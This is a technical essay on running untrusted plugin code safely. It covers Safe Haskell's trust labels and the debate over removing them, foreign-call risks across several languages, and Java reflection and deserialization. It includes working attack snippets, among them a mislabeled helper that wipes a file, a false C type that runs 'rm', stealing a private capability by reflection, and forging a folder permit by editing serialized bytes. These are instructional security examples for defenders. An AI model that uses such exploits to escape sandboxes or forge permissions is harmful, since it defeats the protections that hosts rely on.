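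3. `Prelude` is Trustworthy and belongs to `base`, which the user trusts. If its own safe imports pass, `Prelude` is trusted, and therefore so are Buggle and M.

The user doesn't have to decide whether to trust Wuggle's author, because GHC would not compile Buggle as Safe if it used `unsafePerformIO`. P's author could use that function in M and GHC would still compile the module, so the user has to decide whether to trust P. If someone later finds a vulnerability in P, the user can withdraw that trust, and safe code that imports M will no longer compile.

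### When an untrusted author chooses the labels

Unless the user passes the flag `-fpackage-trust`, GHC behaves as if the user trusted every package. Terei and colleagues show a sample session in which GHC reports that `Data.ByteString` is in an untrusted package, that package trust is off, and that the module is trusted.

This does no harm when the authors of the labels are honest. A hostile author can write a library with one module in it:

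```haskell
{-# LANGUAGE Trustworthy #-}
module Helper (run) where
import System.IO.Unsafe

run :: IO a -> a
run = unsafePerformIO
```

The plugin itself can then carry the Safe label:

```haskell
{-# LANGUAGE Safe #-}
module Danger (runMe) where
import RIO
import Helper

runMe :: RIO ()
runMe = case run (writeFile "thesis.txt" "") of
  () -> return ()
```

`Danger` contains no banned feature and imports only modules labeled Safe or Trustworthy, so GHC accepts it with the flag off. When the host runs `Danger`, it empties the file. With the flag on, GHC rejects `Danger` because the host does not trust the library that contains `Helper`.

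The check is off by default because the first release always checked packages, which caused trouble for people who had no interest in Safe Haskell. When a library author added Safe labels, the library would fail to compile for users who had not marked its dependencies as trusted. Terei and colleagues argue that making the check optional does not weaken the guarantees, because the rule is recursive and compiling a host's top-level module with the flag on still checks the whole chain below it. This is correct, but a host whose developers do not know about the flag gets no protection from a false label. In his 2012 blog post *Unintuitive facts about Safe Haskell*, Edward Yang advises anyone who runs untrusted code to use the flag every time and to trust packages sparingly.

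The host must also control the labels in the source files it compiles itself. GHC's manual recommends passing `-XSafe` on the command line, where it takes precedence over any label in the file.

### Safety without a security policy

Safe code may use `IO`, so it can still delete files. Terei and colleagues use "safety" for the properties that the compiler guarantees and "security" for rules about what a program should be allowed to do. They leave security to libraries such as `RIO`. The host is protected only if it requires an `RIO` action from the plugin and never runs any of the plugin's `IO` actions.

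The designers demonstrated Safe Haskell with GHCi Online, a website that ran Haskell code from unknown visitors. Its policy was a six-line wrapper like `RIO` but without file operations. Two earlier services, Lambdabot and TryHaskell, allowed only pure expressions and relied on a list of permitted modules. The designers considered building a similar list into Safe Haskell. With that list and a ban on foreign calls, a host could let a plugin use plain `IO`, because the plugin could perform only the actions those modules provided. They decided that this would add complexity for little benefit, since types like `RIO` can express the same limits and more elaborate ones.

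Because Safe Haskell leaves policy to libraries, the host's author can expose a dangerous constructor by accident. Suppose the author moves the constructor `UnsafeRIO` from the `RIO` module into `RIO.Internal` so that other parts of the host can use it. Everything in `RIO.Internal` is ordinary, type-safe Haskell, so if the author adds no label, GHC infers that the module is Safe. A plugin can then import it and wrap any `IO` action. GHC cannot detect that the constructor is dangerous, so the author has to label the module Unsafe. Yang describes the same problem in a library for web pages. If its internal module exports a way to build page content without the usual escaping, untrusted code can use it to inject scripts.

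Safe Haskell does not catch the mistake of exporting `runRIO` as a record field, because replacing a field's contents is a normal part of the language.

### Compilation and exhausted resources

A plugin can also attack the host during compilation through features other than Template Haskell. According to Terei and colleagues, the related quasiquotation feature and annotations also execute code at that stage, and preprocessors may read files that the host did not mean to share. According to GHC's manual, a custom preprocessor can start any process, or rewrite the source just before compilation to change its Safe Haskell settings. The designers believed that a host could make GHC itself safe by disabling a short list of such features. But a Haskell package may also come with its own build program, which has to read and write files, and they expected this program to be hard to handle without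 an operating-system sandbox. The manual recommends compiling untrusted code in a container or as a user with very few permissions.

Safe Haskell also doesn't limit how much memory or processor time a plugin uses. The only remedy the designers knew of was operating-system limits on a whole process, which they considered heavy-handed. Haskell code can request that a thread stop, but in 2012 a loop that allocated no memory could keep running forever despite the request. Yang called this a major deficiency and noted that the bug report was already seven years old.

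So a careful host needs protection from the operating system in any case, and critics later asked what Safe Haskell added to it.

### Complaints from library authors

Most of the labeling work falls on people who do not run untrusted code. In a comment on Yang's post, Omari Norman, a Haskell programmer, described trying to use Safe Haskell to enforce good style. Common libraries for dates and regular expressions had no Trustworthy labels, so every module that imported them, directly or indirectly, became Unsafe. Marking the packages as trusted did not help, because package trust counts only for modules that their author has labeled Trustworthy, and some authors did not want to bother with labels. Norman could either recompile the libraries with a different label or write a Trustworthy module that only re-exported them.

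A module can also lose its label for reasons unrelated to safety. A GHC bug report, *reexport IsList class from a trustworthy module*, describes a small package, `data-default`, that GHC used to infer as Safe. One of its dependencies then added support for a convenient list notation, which required importing a GHC module that also contains unsafe functions, so GHC began to infer that both packages were Unsafe. In *Make GHC.Types trustworthy*, a contributor who did not use Safe Haskell reported that its checks blocked an import of `Type`, a basic definition.

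*Trustworthy is still nearly unusable*, another bug report, complains that warnings increase when dependencies become safer. Suppose a library module imports `Data.Sequence`, which has no label but which GHC infers to be Safe. If the author labels the module Safe, GHC can warn that it relies on an inferred label, which might change. If the author labels it Trustworthy, GHC can warn that it qualifies for Safe. Leaving the label off passes the problem to whoever imports the module. The maintainer who filed the report worked around this by importing an empty module labeled Unsafe, so that Trustworthy became the best label available. That silences the warnings, but users then have to trust the author about code that the compiler could have checked.

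### The debate over removal

In an April 2021 message to a Haskell mailing list, titled *Safe Haskell?*, Richard Eisenberg, one of the designers of GHC's role system, asked whether anyone relied on the feature's guarantees. He did not count people who add labels only so that others can import their libraries. He gave two reasons to consider removing the feature. It required hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code in GHC, which busy volunteers had to understand and maintain. It was also unclear which guarantees GHC delivered, since there was a known way to write `unsafeCoerce` in safe code (GHC issue 9562).

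The trust check itself could also fail. The bug report *Safe import should not be accepted* describes a development version of GHC that accepted `import safe Unsafe.Coerce` in modules labeled Trustworthy or Unsafe, although releases 8.10 and 9.0 had rejected it. The development version still rejected the import in Safe modules, so a plugin could not have used `unsafeCoerce` directly. But programmers writing Trustworthy modules could no longer rely on `safe` to check the imports they did not want to vouch for themselves.

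Chris Smith replied the same day and did not object to removing Safe Haskell, which Smith had used on a server that ran students' code for a class. The server had lasted about a year and had caused Smith "great anxiety", because it was never entirely clear that it was safe. It also needed extra checks at build time and close monitoring of resources. Smith now thought a virtual machine would do the job far better.

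Eisenberg began writing a proposal to remove the feature, but decided against it four days after the first message. In a second message, Eisenberg compared Haskell to a camp in an open field and Safe Haskell to a crumbling earth wall along two sides of it. The wall was mostly an obstacle as it stood, but Eisenberg thought it would be better to repair and complete it than to clear it away. Eisenberg thought this made sense only as part of a larger security overhaul and did not offer to lead one.

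The question came up again in December 2022, when Hécate, in *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, wrote to GHC's developers that the status quo was "terrible" and that half-measures would only lead back to it. One complaint was that Haskell's rules for version numbers did not specify whether changing a module's label counts as a breaking change. Another was that the safe language includes everything GHC offers except the features on a list, so a new extension is allowed until someone adds it to that list. `DerivingVia`, which can break module boundaries in the same way as newtype deriving, was not on the list until May 2021. This seems to me the most serious complaint for a host that runs untrusted code, because GHC will accept code that uses an unsafe extension missing from the list.

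Hécate suggested that if GHC's developers removed Safe Haskell, they could keep the restriction on `IO` under another name and drop strict type safety, which seemed to cause most of the trouble. Smith (2022), in the same thread, replied that restricting `IO` is impossible without strict type safety. Smith is right, because a plugin that can perform an unchecked cast can turn any `IO` action into an `RIO` action. Smith's example, newtype deriving, is now weaker because GHC no longer lets it convert between `IO` and `RIO` when the constructor is hidden. Newtype deriving can still break other abstractions that lack a necessary role annotation.

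Smith also objected to the claim that Safe Haskell is only as good as the labels library authors write, arguing that a label can never compromise safety because only the user's decision to trust a package can. This is true with `-fpackage-trust` on but false with GHC's default settings, as the `Helper` module shows. Although Smith defended the design, he favored removing it because few people used it and it was a heavy burden on GHC and library developers.

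Others in the thread doubted the whole approach. One participant, quoted in Hécate's reply, distrusted any system that runs untrusted code in the same memory as the host and relies almost entirely on checks made before the code runs. Viktor Dukhovni preferred existing virtual machines and containers and thought Safe Haskell might be "a practical dead-end". Someone pointed out in reply that the `bytestring` package does check array bounds at run time, so safe code might be better protected than Dukhovni supposed.

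Virtual machines can limit memory and processor time, and still offer protection if the compiler has a bug. They are the better choice for a server that runs complete programs by strangers, such as Smith's. But they isolate whole processes. `RIO` lets a plugin and its host share one process and exchange Haskell values directly, while confining only the plugin to approved files. With a virtual machine, the developer has to run the plugin separately and design a channel between it and the host. Terei and colleagues had this difference in mind when they called operating-system protections coarse and difficult to modify. Using both also makes sense, and the manual's advice on compilation already assumes some isolation.

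### Status in 2026

Safe Haskell is still part of GHC, neither overhauled as Eisenberg wanted nor removed as others wanted. GHC's manual documents it without a deprecation notice. In 2025, GHC's steering committee accepted the GHC proposal *Categorization of Language Extensions*, which sorts many extensions into stable, experimental, legacy and deprecated. It leaves Safe, Trustworthy and Unsafe uncategorized, along with about 40 others. According to the committee's discussion, the proposal was meant to record the status quo and put off contentious cases, so the omission is not a decision for or against Safe Haskell. Under GHC's rules, developers must deprecate an extension before they remove it, which would give users some warning.

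The labels are still maintained. On 20 May 2026, a change by Wolfgang Jeltsch, *Turn `Trustworthy` into `Safe` in `base` where possible*, was merged into GHC's main branch. It relabels five standard library modules as Safe: `Control.Exception`, `Control.Monad.IO.Class`, `Data.Fixed`, `Data.List.NonEmpty` and `System.Timeout`. The compiler now checks these modules itself, whereas users previously had to rely on the library authors' promise. The change also removes a comment in `Data.List.NonEmpty` to the effect that the module could not be Safe because of the same list notation that made `data-default` lose its label.

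A module's label can also change from Safe to Trustworthy when developers reorganize the library. Two work branches, *Move I/O-related `Read` instances into `base`* and one by Teo Camarasu, make this change to `Numeric` and `Data.Bool` as they move more code into those modules. Even with the May change, a host that turns on `-fpackage-trust` has to trust `base`, because other modules in it, including `Prelude`, remain Trustworthy.

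## Calls to foreign code

Safe Haskell bans `unsafePerformIO`, but it lets an untrusted module call C functions that are declared with an `IO` type. Such calls go through a foreign function interface (FFI), the part of a language that calls code written in another language. The compiler does not analyze the C code, so the accuracy of a foreign function's type depends on the programmer who declared it.

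### What happens during a call

C's `system` function hands a line of text to the command shell and returns a status number. *Foreign Function Interface*, a chapter of the Haskell 2010 standard, uses it as an example. An import looks like this:

```haskell
foreign import ccall "stdlib.h system"
  shell :: Ptr CChar -> IO CInt
```

`Ptr CChar` is the address of some text, and `CInt` is a C integer. The call then works as follows:

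1. The programmer writes the type. The standard does not require the compiler to compare it with the C function's own type.
2. The compiler uses that type to decide how many arguments to pass, where to put them and what to expect back. The linker finds the C function by name.
3. The C function runs in the same process as the Haskell program. It can read and write all of the program's memory, and the operating system gives it the same access to files and the network.
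4. When the function returns, the program treats the bits it left behind as a value of the declared type.

The standard explains why it does not require a check. A Haskell compiler would need a separate type checker for C. An easier option is to generate a C declaration from the Haskell type and have a C compiler compare it with the real one, but Haskell types lacked some of the necessary information, such as C's `const` marker. GHC's *Foreign function interface (FFI)*, a chapter of the compiler's manual, describes a later option, `capi`, that makes the call through the library's C header. A C compiler can then use the real declaration to convert or reject mismatched arguments. It still can't check the function's effects, because C headers do not record whether a function opens files.

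### False types and corrupted memory

A foreign call can break a guarantee in two ways, which need different remedies. One is a false type, as in the foreign-import attack on `RIO`. With the declaration above, a plugin author only has to delete `IO`:

```haskell
foreign import ccall "stdlib.h system"
  shell :: Ptr CChar -> CInt

runMe :: RIO ()
runMe = case shell (Ptr "rm thesis.txt"#) of
  0 -> return ()
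  _ -> error "could not delete the file"
```

(The `#` marks text that the program can pass to C by address.) Here `system` does what its documentation describes, and only the declaration is wrong. According to the standard, the program's behavior is undefined if an impure function lacks an `IO` type.

Programmers can also give a foreign function the wrong type by mistake. In old-style C, a function can declare a parameter as `float` but receive it as a `double`, because C widens `float` arguments when the function has no prototype. A Haskell programmer who copies `float` from the C source therefore declares the wrong type.

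The other failure is corrupted memory, which can happen even when the declaration is accurate. OpenJDK's *JEP 472* (2023), a proposal to restrict native code in Java, gives the example of a C function that takes a number from Java, treats it as a memory address, and writes a 3 there. The Java declaration correctly describes the function as taking a number and returning nothing, but if the address belongs to the Java runtime, the program may crash long after the function has returned. Memory can also be corrupted in Haskell. GHC lets a C function receive the address of a Haskell array, but some combinations of array and call are unsound, for example because the garbage collector may move the array during the call. According to GHC's manual, the compiler does not reject these combinations, and the errors probably won't show up until the next garbage collection.

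A reviewer can look for false types by comparing a program's foreign declarations with the documentation of the C functions, but has to examine the C code itself to rule out memory corruption. Memory corruption is also harder to contain, because the C code may overwrite data unrelated to the call, such as the list of folders that a host's `pathOK` uses.

A false type can also cause memory corruption. A USENIX article by the designers of Omniglot, a framework for calling C libraries safely from Rust, stresses this connection. Suppose a C function returns one of three colors, and the Rust declaration gives it a result type whose only values are 0, 1 and 2. The compiler may implement a three-way choice on the result as a table lookup without a range check, since no other value should exist. If the C function returns 7, the program reads an address from beyond the end of the table and jumps to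 it.

### How languages treat the declaration

The table compares several languages on the assumption that the C code does not corrupt memory. If it does, none of the guarantees survive.

| Interface | Who supplies the foreign function's type | Does the effect or capability type survive the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell, `IO` import | The programmer | Yes, because `IO` already permits every effect |
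| Haskell, pure import | The programmer | Only if the C function really is pure |
| OCaml `external` | The programmer | There is no effect type to lose; C code can forge values of private types |
| Rust `extern` block | The programmer | There is no effect type; ownership rules hold only if the C code obeys them |
| Java Native Interface (JNI) | The programmer | No; C code can use private fields and methods |
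| Java's Foreign Function & Memory (FFM) API | The programmer, while the program runs | There is no effect type, and C code can still act without a capability |
| Go's cgo | A tool that reads the C declarations | There is no effect type, and C code can still act without a capability |

In OCaml, a programmer declares a foreign function with the word `external`, a type, and the name of the C function. A library's interface may list the function as an ordinary value, which hides the use of C, and the manual notes that with suitable build settings, the library's users do not need to know that it refers to C code. OCaml decides how many arguments to pass by counting the arrows in the declared type, without expanding type abbreviations. If `int_endo` is short for `int -> int`, the compiler passes one argument to a function of type `int_endo -> int_endo` and two to a function of type `(int -> int)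 -> (int -> int)`, although the types are equal. An `external` declaration can also produce an unchecked cast without any C code. The built-in operation `%identity` returns its argument unchanged, and a programmer can declare it with the type `'a -> 'b`.

Rust makes the programmer's responsibility more visible. Since the 2024 edition of the language, programmers have had to write the word `unsafe` on every block of foreign declarations:

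```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    pub safe fn sqrt(x: f64) -> f64;
    pub unsafe fn strlen(text: *const c_char) -> usize;
}
```

According to Rust's edition guide, the compiler cannot verify these signatures, and it would be unreasonable to expect every caller to do so. Whoever writes the block is therefore responsible for them. That person can also mark a function `safe`, as with `sqrt` here, so that callers can use it like any other function. The *Unsafety* page of Rust's language reference classifies calls to functions not marked `safe` as operations that safe code cannot perform.

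Rust's types don't record effects, but they do record ownership, which determines who may change or free a piece of memory. A foreign signature can include ownership rules, but *Mind the Boundary* (2026) points out that no mechanism makes a C library respect them. In *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024) looked for such failures by running Rust libraries and the C code they call in two linked interpreters. They found 47 cases of undefined or undesired behavior in 37 libraries. Three of the bugs were in libraries averaging more than 10,000 downloads a day, and one was in a library that the Rust Project maintains. Many of the 47 broke Rust's rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory. This method finds errors only in code that runs, so the count is a minimum for the libraries they tested.

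Declarations like these are a common reason for leaving Rust's safe subset. For *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024), McCormack, Dougan and colleagues interviewed 19 developers who regularly wrote unsafe code and surveyed another 160. Most used unsafe code to call foreign functions. They tried to keep it small and well documented, but they rarely audited their dependencies.

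Java's older interface, JNI, gives C code a set of functions for working with Java objects, and these ignore Java's access rules. The append-only log from Joe-E shows the effect. A plugin declares `static native void erase(Log log)` and supplies this C function:

```c
void Java_Plugin_erase(JNIEnv *env, jclass self, jobject log) {
  jclass logClass = (*env)->GetObjectClass(env, log);
  jfieldID field = (*env)->GetFieldID(env, logClass,
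                       "content", "Ljava/lang/StringBuilder;");
  jobject entries = (*env)->GetObjectField(env, log, field);
  jclass builder = (*env)->GetObjectClass(env, entries);
  jmethodID setLength =
      (*env)->GetMethodID(env, builder, "setLength", "(I)V");
  (*env)->CallVoidMethod(env, entries, setLength, 0);
}
```

The function fetches the private `content` field and sets its length to zero. The plugin thus uses an append capability to erase the content, without corrupting memory or exploiting a bug.

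The newer FFM API, which OpenJDK prefers to JNI, does not offer C code this route to private fields. But the programmer still describes the C function by hand. Oracle's Java documentation page *Restricted Methods* explains that the linker cannot check this description, because symbols in a C library usually don't record the number or types of a function's arguments. A wrong description can crash the program, and C code that corrupts memory can still change a private field.

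Go is the exception on the first point. Its cgo tool uses a C compiler to read the library's declarations and derives the Go types from them, which prevents many simple mismatches. This does not protect against a hostile author, who can include their own C code in the package. Cgo is on by default for ordinary builds on a machine with a C compiler, and a host can turn it off with `CGO_ENABLED=0`. But Go packages may also contain assembly code, which that setting does not exclude.

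### Restricting who may call C

Safe Haskell's `IO` rule rejects the falsely pure type in the `shell` example, but GHC still does not check the rest of the type against the C function. A Safe module can declare the wrong arguments, and running the resulting action can then corrupt memory. A host that runs only the plugin's `RIO` value never runs that action.

This protection also depends on GHC's rule that a module may use another module's newtype in a foreign declaration only if it has access to the newtype's constructor. GHC accepts a newtype around `IO` wherever the standard requires `IO`, so that programmers can import C functions directly into a restricted type. Without this rule, a plugin could declare `shell :: Ptr CChar -> RIO CInt`. The host hides `UnsafeRIO`, so GHC rejects the declaration.

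Pony restricts which packages may call C. Pony's *Overview* of its foreign interface warns that foreign calls can void the language's guarantees about crashes, memory and concurrency. Pony's *Trust Boundary* describes a compiler option for limiting them:

```
ponyc --safe=files:net:process my_project
```

With this option, the compiler rejects C calls in every user-supplied package except the three named. A build without `--safe` does not apply this restriction. Pony's *C shims*, from a preview of the tutorial, describes a newer feature in which the compiler also compiles C files that it finds in a package's folder. Under `--safe`, such a file is an error if its package is not on the list.

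Java's fence also works by module, but it operates when the program runs. The person who starts the application names the modules that may use native code:

```
java --enable-native-access=M1,M2 ...
```

Java restricts both loading a C library and linking to its functions, as part of a wider policy called integrity by default, under which applications rather than libraries decide when to give up a guarantee. Loading needs its own permission because a library can run code as soon as the program loads it. A module that merely calls a native method in another module needs no permission. An application that uses JavaFX, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, therefore grants native access to JavaFX's own modules but not to the modules that use them, as OpenJDK's *JDK-8347744* explains.

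Java does not yet enforce this restriction by default. A second option, `--illegal-native-access`, sets what happens when a module without permission tries one of these steps. `allow` lets it proceed silently, `warn` lets it proceed with a warning, and `deny` throws an exception. JDK 24 made `warn` the default for both JNI and the FFM API. In earlier releases, once a user had granted native access to some modules, a restricted FFM call from any other module caused an exception, so the change temporarily weakened the rule for the FFM API. According to Oracle's reference page for the `java` launcher, `warn` is still the default in JDK 28, which is in development, and `deny` will become the default in a future release.

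By default, a Java host that runs an untrusted plugin gets at most one warning of each kind about the plugin's module, and the C code still runs. The host can already set `deny` to block such calls. It should also avoid `--enable-native-access=ALL-UNNAMED`, which grants access to everything on the class path, where Java libraries are traditionally placed. A module with native access can also grant it to another module.

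Pony's and Java's lists have the same weakness as Safe Haskell's Trustworthy label. They identify whose C code the host relies on but do not guarantee that a permitted package has a safe interface. If a listed package exports a function that writes to any address its caller supplies, code outside the list can corrupt memory by calling that function.

### Launching another program

A program can also reach foreign code by starting another program. The C function `system` is one way to do this, and most standard libraries have their own. No type describes what a shell command does. Suppose the host adds an operation for commands to the `RIO` interface:

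```haskell
rioCommand :: String -> RIO String
```

The type is the same whether the command string prints today's date or deletes the user's home folder. A new program normally has its own memory, so it cannot corrupt the host's by accident. But it has the same rights to files and the network as the host, unless the host restricts it. The restrictions of the host's language also don't apply to it. For example, a plugin could write an ordinary Haskell file that uses `unsafePerformIO`, start GHC to compile it without any Safe Haskell flags, and run the result.

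Restrictions on C calls do not stop code from running C in a separate process. Java's native-access option controls libraries that run inside the Java process, but it does not stop Java code from launching a separate program. Pony's example list of packages allowed to call C includes `process`, the standard package for starting programs. Packages that are not on the list can still use `process` to run C code in a separate process if they hold the capability its functions require.

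Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023) accept a similar limit in *JEP draft*, which states Java's integrity policy. Java code can use ordinary file operations to alter a compiled class file on disk before the runtime loads it, and they make the operating system responsible for preventing this. It makes sense to divide responsibility for commands in the same way. A host can treat the power to launch programs as a separate capability and offer only particular commands, as Odersky and colleagues do with an allowlist in their system for agents. The host must still consider what each command can do with its arguments. For example, the Unix file-search tool `find` can also run any other program on the files it finds.

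### Isolating the foreign code

A host that needs a C library but does not trust it can run the library in a separate process to keep it out of the host's memory. The host sends the arguments as a message, the other process calls the C function, and the host checks the reply before using it. A bug in the library can then corrupt only that process's memory. The host must also use the operating system to remove the process's access to files and the network, or the library could perform effects that do not appear in the host's types.

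Running foreign code in a separate process works with existing compiled libraries, but it makes every call slower. An ordinary C call typically takes nanoseconds, while an exchange between two processes takes microseconds and usually involves copying the data. The extra time hardly matters for a library that decodes one large image per request, but it could dominate the running time of a program that calls a small mathematical function millions of times.

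Another way is to compile the C code to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. A WebAssembly module normally works in its own block of memory, and the runtime stops any access outside it. The module has no direct access to the operating system and can call only the functions that the host passes to it, much like code that holds capabilities. A module given no such functions cannot open a file, even if it is malicious. If the host also gives it fresh memory for each call, a pure type is close to accurate, because the module cannot carry information from one call to the next. However, the code may run more slowly than native code, and the host often has to copy data into and out of the module's memory. This approach also requires C source that can be compiled to WebAssembly.

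With either method, a bug in the C library can still corrupt the library's own data and produce a wrong answer, and the host may give that answer a false type. Omniglot, which Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues (2025) present in *Building Bridges*, therefore combines memory isolation with validation. Isolation prevents an unmodified C library from overwriting the Rust program's memory, and validation checks that the library's values are valid for their Rust types before the program relies on them. In the color example, Omniglot would reject the 7 before it reached the table lookup. Schuermann and colleagues designed it to avoid high-overhead operations such as copying. They built prototypes for ordinary Linux programs and for an operating-system kernel written in Rust.

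Validating a return value cannot show whether the function was pure. A C function might return a valid number after sending a file over the network, so a host that enforces effect guarantees must restrict the library's access to the operating system as well as to memory.

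## Reflection and deserialization

A Java plugin can access another class's private data without any C code. Java's standard library includes reflection, which lets a program look up classes, fields and methods by name while it runs. One reflection method turns off the language's access rules, so a plugin can take a capability that another object keeps private. The library also includes deserialization, which rebuilds objects from stored bytes and usually skips the checks that run when a program creates an object normally, so a plugin can sometimes use it to forge a capability.

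### An odd number in an even counter

Pressler and colleagues use a small counter, slightly shortened here, to show what reflection can do:

```java
public final class EvenCounter {
    private int x = 0;
    public void incrementByTwo() { x += 2; }
    public int value() { return x; }
}
```

Because `x` is private, only these methods can change it. It starts at zero and moves in steps of two, so someone who has read nothing else in the program can conclude that `value()` is always even. But another class in the same application can do this:

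```java
Field x = EvenCounter.class.getDeclaredField("x");
x.setAccessible(true);
x.setInt(counter, 3);
```

The first line finds the field by name. The second calls `setAccessible`, which turns off reflection's usual check for `private`. Without that call, the third line would throw an exception. The counter now holds 3. Reflection that ignores access rules this way is called deep reflection.

The code is well typed, since 3 is an integer, and the program does not crash. But nobody can rely on the counter being even without checking every class the application loads. Oracle (2023) notes in slides that the offending line may be in a dependency four levels down.

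### Taking a capability from a private field

Deep reflection can also read private fields, which is worse for a host that relies on capabilities. Mettler and colleagues describe a currency for an online game. A `Currency` object is a capability to mint money, and a `Purse` holds some of that money. Slightly adapted, the classes are:

```java
public final class Currency { }

public final class Purse {
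    private long balance;
    private final Currency currency;

    public Purse(Currency c, long amount) {
        balance = amount;
        currency = c;
    }
    // plus a way to make an empty purse, and a checked transfer
}
```

Each purse keeps its `Currency` object so that the transfer method can refuse money from a different currency. No method hands that object out, so a player with a purse can spend but not mint. With deep reflection, the player can do both:

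```java
Field f = Purse.class.getDeclaredField("currency");
f.setAccessible(true);
Currency mint = (Currency) f.get(myPurse);
Purse rich = new Purse(mint, 1_000_000);
```

The new purse contains the genuine `Currency` object, so every later transfer accepts its money. The `currency` field is final, which in Java means that the program may assign it only once, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the attack doesn't change any field.

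The same four lines, with the names changed, would work against many restricted capabilities. To give a plugin access to one folder, a programmer typically writes a class that holds a more powerful object in a private field and offers a few safe methods. A plugin that can read the field gets the more powerful object.

### sun.misc.Unsafe and run-time agents

Java's developers added the class `sun.misc.Unsafe` in 2002 for low-level work inside the JDK, the standard Java implementation and libraries. *JEP 471* (Pressler and Buckley) counts 87 methods in the class, 79 of which access memory directly. The developers assumed that only JDK code would call these methods, and that it would first check carefully that each call was safe. But Java had no way in 2002 to stop other code from using the class, and library authors adopted it for speed.

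The usual way to obtain an `Unsafe` object is itself deep reflection, on a private field named `theUnsafe`. After that, a plugin can change the counter without calling `setAccessible` on it:

```java
long place = unsafe.objectFieldOffset(
    EvenCounter.class.getDeclaredField("x"));
unsafe.putInt(counter, place, 3);
```

`objectFieldOffset` returns the field's position within the object, and `putInt` writes an integer there, even if the field holds something else, such as a reference to another object. Deep reflection would reject that write because it still checks types. `Unsafe` also reads and writes array elements without checking that they exist. A plugin can therefore use `Unsafe` to break type safety as well as access rules, much as it could with C code.

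The `allocateInstance` method also matters for capabilities because it creates an object of a given class without running any constructor, the code that normally sets up a new object and checks its inputs. Suppose a host treats any object of class `AdminToken` as proof of permission and keeps the class's only constructor private. A plugin can still get such an object with a single call to `allocateInstance`.

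An agent changes the program's code instead of its data. Developers use agents for monitoring and profiling, to insert measurements into classes that are already running. As Pressler and colleagues point out, an agent could redefine `EvenCounter` so that `incrementByTwo` adds one. An agent could also redefine an authorization check so that it always succeeds. A reviewer reading the source code would see neither change.

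### Building objects without their constructors

Serialization turns an object into bytes that a program can store or send, and deserialization turns the bytes back into an object. In Java, a class takes part by declaring that it implements the interface `Serializable`. For an ordinary class of this kind, deserialization works as follows:

1. The bytes name a class and give a value for each of its fields.
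2. Java finds the class and allocates an object of it.
3. It runs a constructor, but not the class's own. As OpenJDK explains, it calls the no-argument constructor of the nearest superclass that is not `Serializable`. For many classes that is `Object`, whose constructor does nothing.
4. It copies the values from the bytes directly into the fields, including private and final ones.

A class can define a method, `readObject`, that repeats the constructor's checks at the end, but its author has to remember to write it.

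Third-party deserialization libraries have often used deep reflection to get the same result. Pressler and colleagues describe a library that reads JSON and sets `x` in an `EvenCounter` to whatever number the JSON contains. The library's author means no harm, but if the application doesn't reject odd numbers in its input, it ends up with an odd `EvenCounter`. An attacker can cause this just by sending text, without running any code in the program.

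Mettler and colleagues found another way to get hold of an object that failed its constructor's checks. In their example, the constructor of a class `OddInt` throws an exception if it receives an even number. An attacker writes a subclass that passes 0 to this constructor and defines a `finalize` method, which Java's garbage collector calls before it discards an object. The constructor fails, but the collector later calls `finalize` on the half-built object, and that method saves a reference to it, so the attacker has an `OddInt` that contains 0. Joe-E prohibits `finalize` methods for this reason.

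### A forged folder permit

Suppose a host wants to let each plugin save files in one folder. It defines a permit that only its own package can create:

```java
public final class FolderPermit implements Serializable {
    private final String folder;

    FolderPermit(String folder) {
        if (!Policy.allows(folder)) throw new SecurityException();
        this.folder = folder;
    }

    public void save(String fileName, String text) { ... }
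}
```

The host gives a plugin a permit for `/data/plugin-a`. The plugin serializes the permit, which is legal for any `Serializable` object, and finds the folder's name among the bytes. It replaces the name with `/data/payroll`, corrects the recorded length, and deserializes the result. Java assigns the new name to `folder` without calling `Policy.allows`. The plugin now holds a genuine `FolderPermit` object for `/data/payroll`, which the host did not grant.

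The game's `Currency` object would resist this attack. If the class were `Serializable`, a plugin could create another `Currency` from bytes, but the transfer method checks whether two purses contain the very same object. The forged `Currency` would be a separate object, so its money would be worthless. A token is easier to forge if its power depends only on its class or the data inside it.

OCaml's version gives up type safety too. Its `Marshal` module converts almost any value to bytes without recording the value's type, as OCaml's *Module Stdlib.Marshal* warns. The function that reads the bytes back has the result type `'a`, so the caller can ask for any type at all, and the compiler believes it. That is enough to write an unchecked cast in one line:

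```ocaml
let cast x = Marshal.from_string (Marshal.to_string x []) 0
```

The compiler gives `cast` the type `'a -> 'b`. If a module hides the fact that `Permit.t` is a string, then `(cast "/" : Permit.t)` is a permit for the whole disk. In Java, the plugin at least had to produce bytes that match the fields of `FolderPermit`. In OCaml, a wrong guess about the representation also compiles, and the program may crash or corrupt its memory when it uses the value.

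### Defenses against forged objects

Java records are classes for simple collections of data. When Java deserializes a record, it calls the record's main constructor, so any checks there run. Deep reflection also can't change a record's fields. If `FolderPermit` were a record, Java would reject bytes that name a folder the policy forbids. But the constructor can only check whether a folder is acceptable, not whether the host ever issued the permit. If `/data/payroll` is a proper folder for some other plugin, the policy may well allow it. A public record must also have a public main constructor, so any plugin could create the permit directly. Records work well for values such as even numbers, which are valid because of what they contain, but a capability's validity also depends on who handed it over.

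An input filter lists the classes that a program may deserialize. If permits never need to leave the program, the host can omit `FolderPermit` from the list, and the attack fails. If the host needs to store permits and read them back, it has to allow the class, and the filter then accepts forged permits along with real ones. A filter can also miss classes. Mondoo's vulnerability database entry *ZDRES-232* describes a flaw, since fixed, in a program that checked the names of ordinary classes but not those of proxies, which are classes that Java generates at run time.

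The simplest rule is not to serialize capabilities. In Java, this means leaving `implements Serializable` off the class, so that the built-in mechanism can't read or write it. By default, OCaml's `Marshal` module rejects functions and objects, which are natural ways to represent a capability, but the caller can allow functions by passing the `Closures` flag. OCaml then stores a position in the program's code together with the values the function uses, and it checks on reading that the bytes come from exactly the same program. A plugin compiled into that program could therefore marshal a function that writes to one folder, change the folder's name in the bytes, and read back a function that writes to another. Because the default only protects honest programmers from mistakes, a host that runs untrusted OCaml code has to deny it the `Marshal` module.

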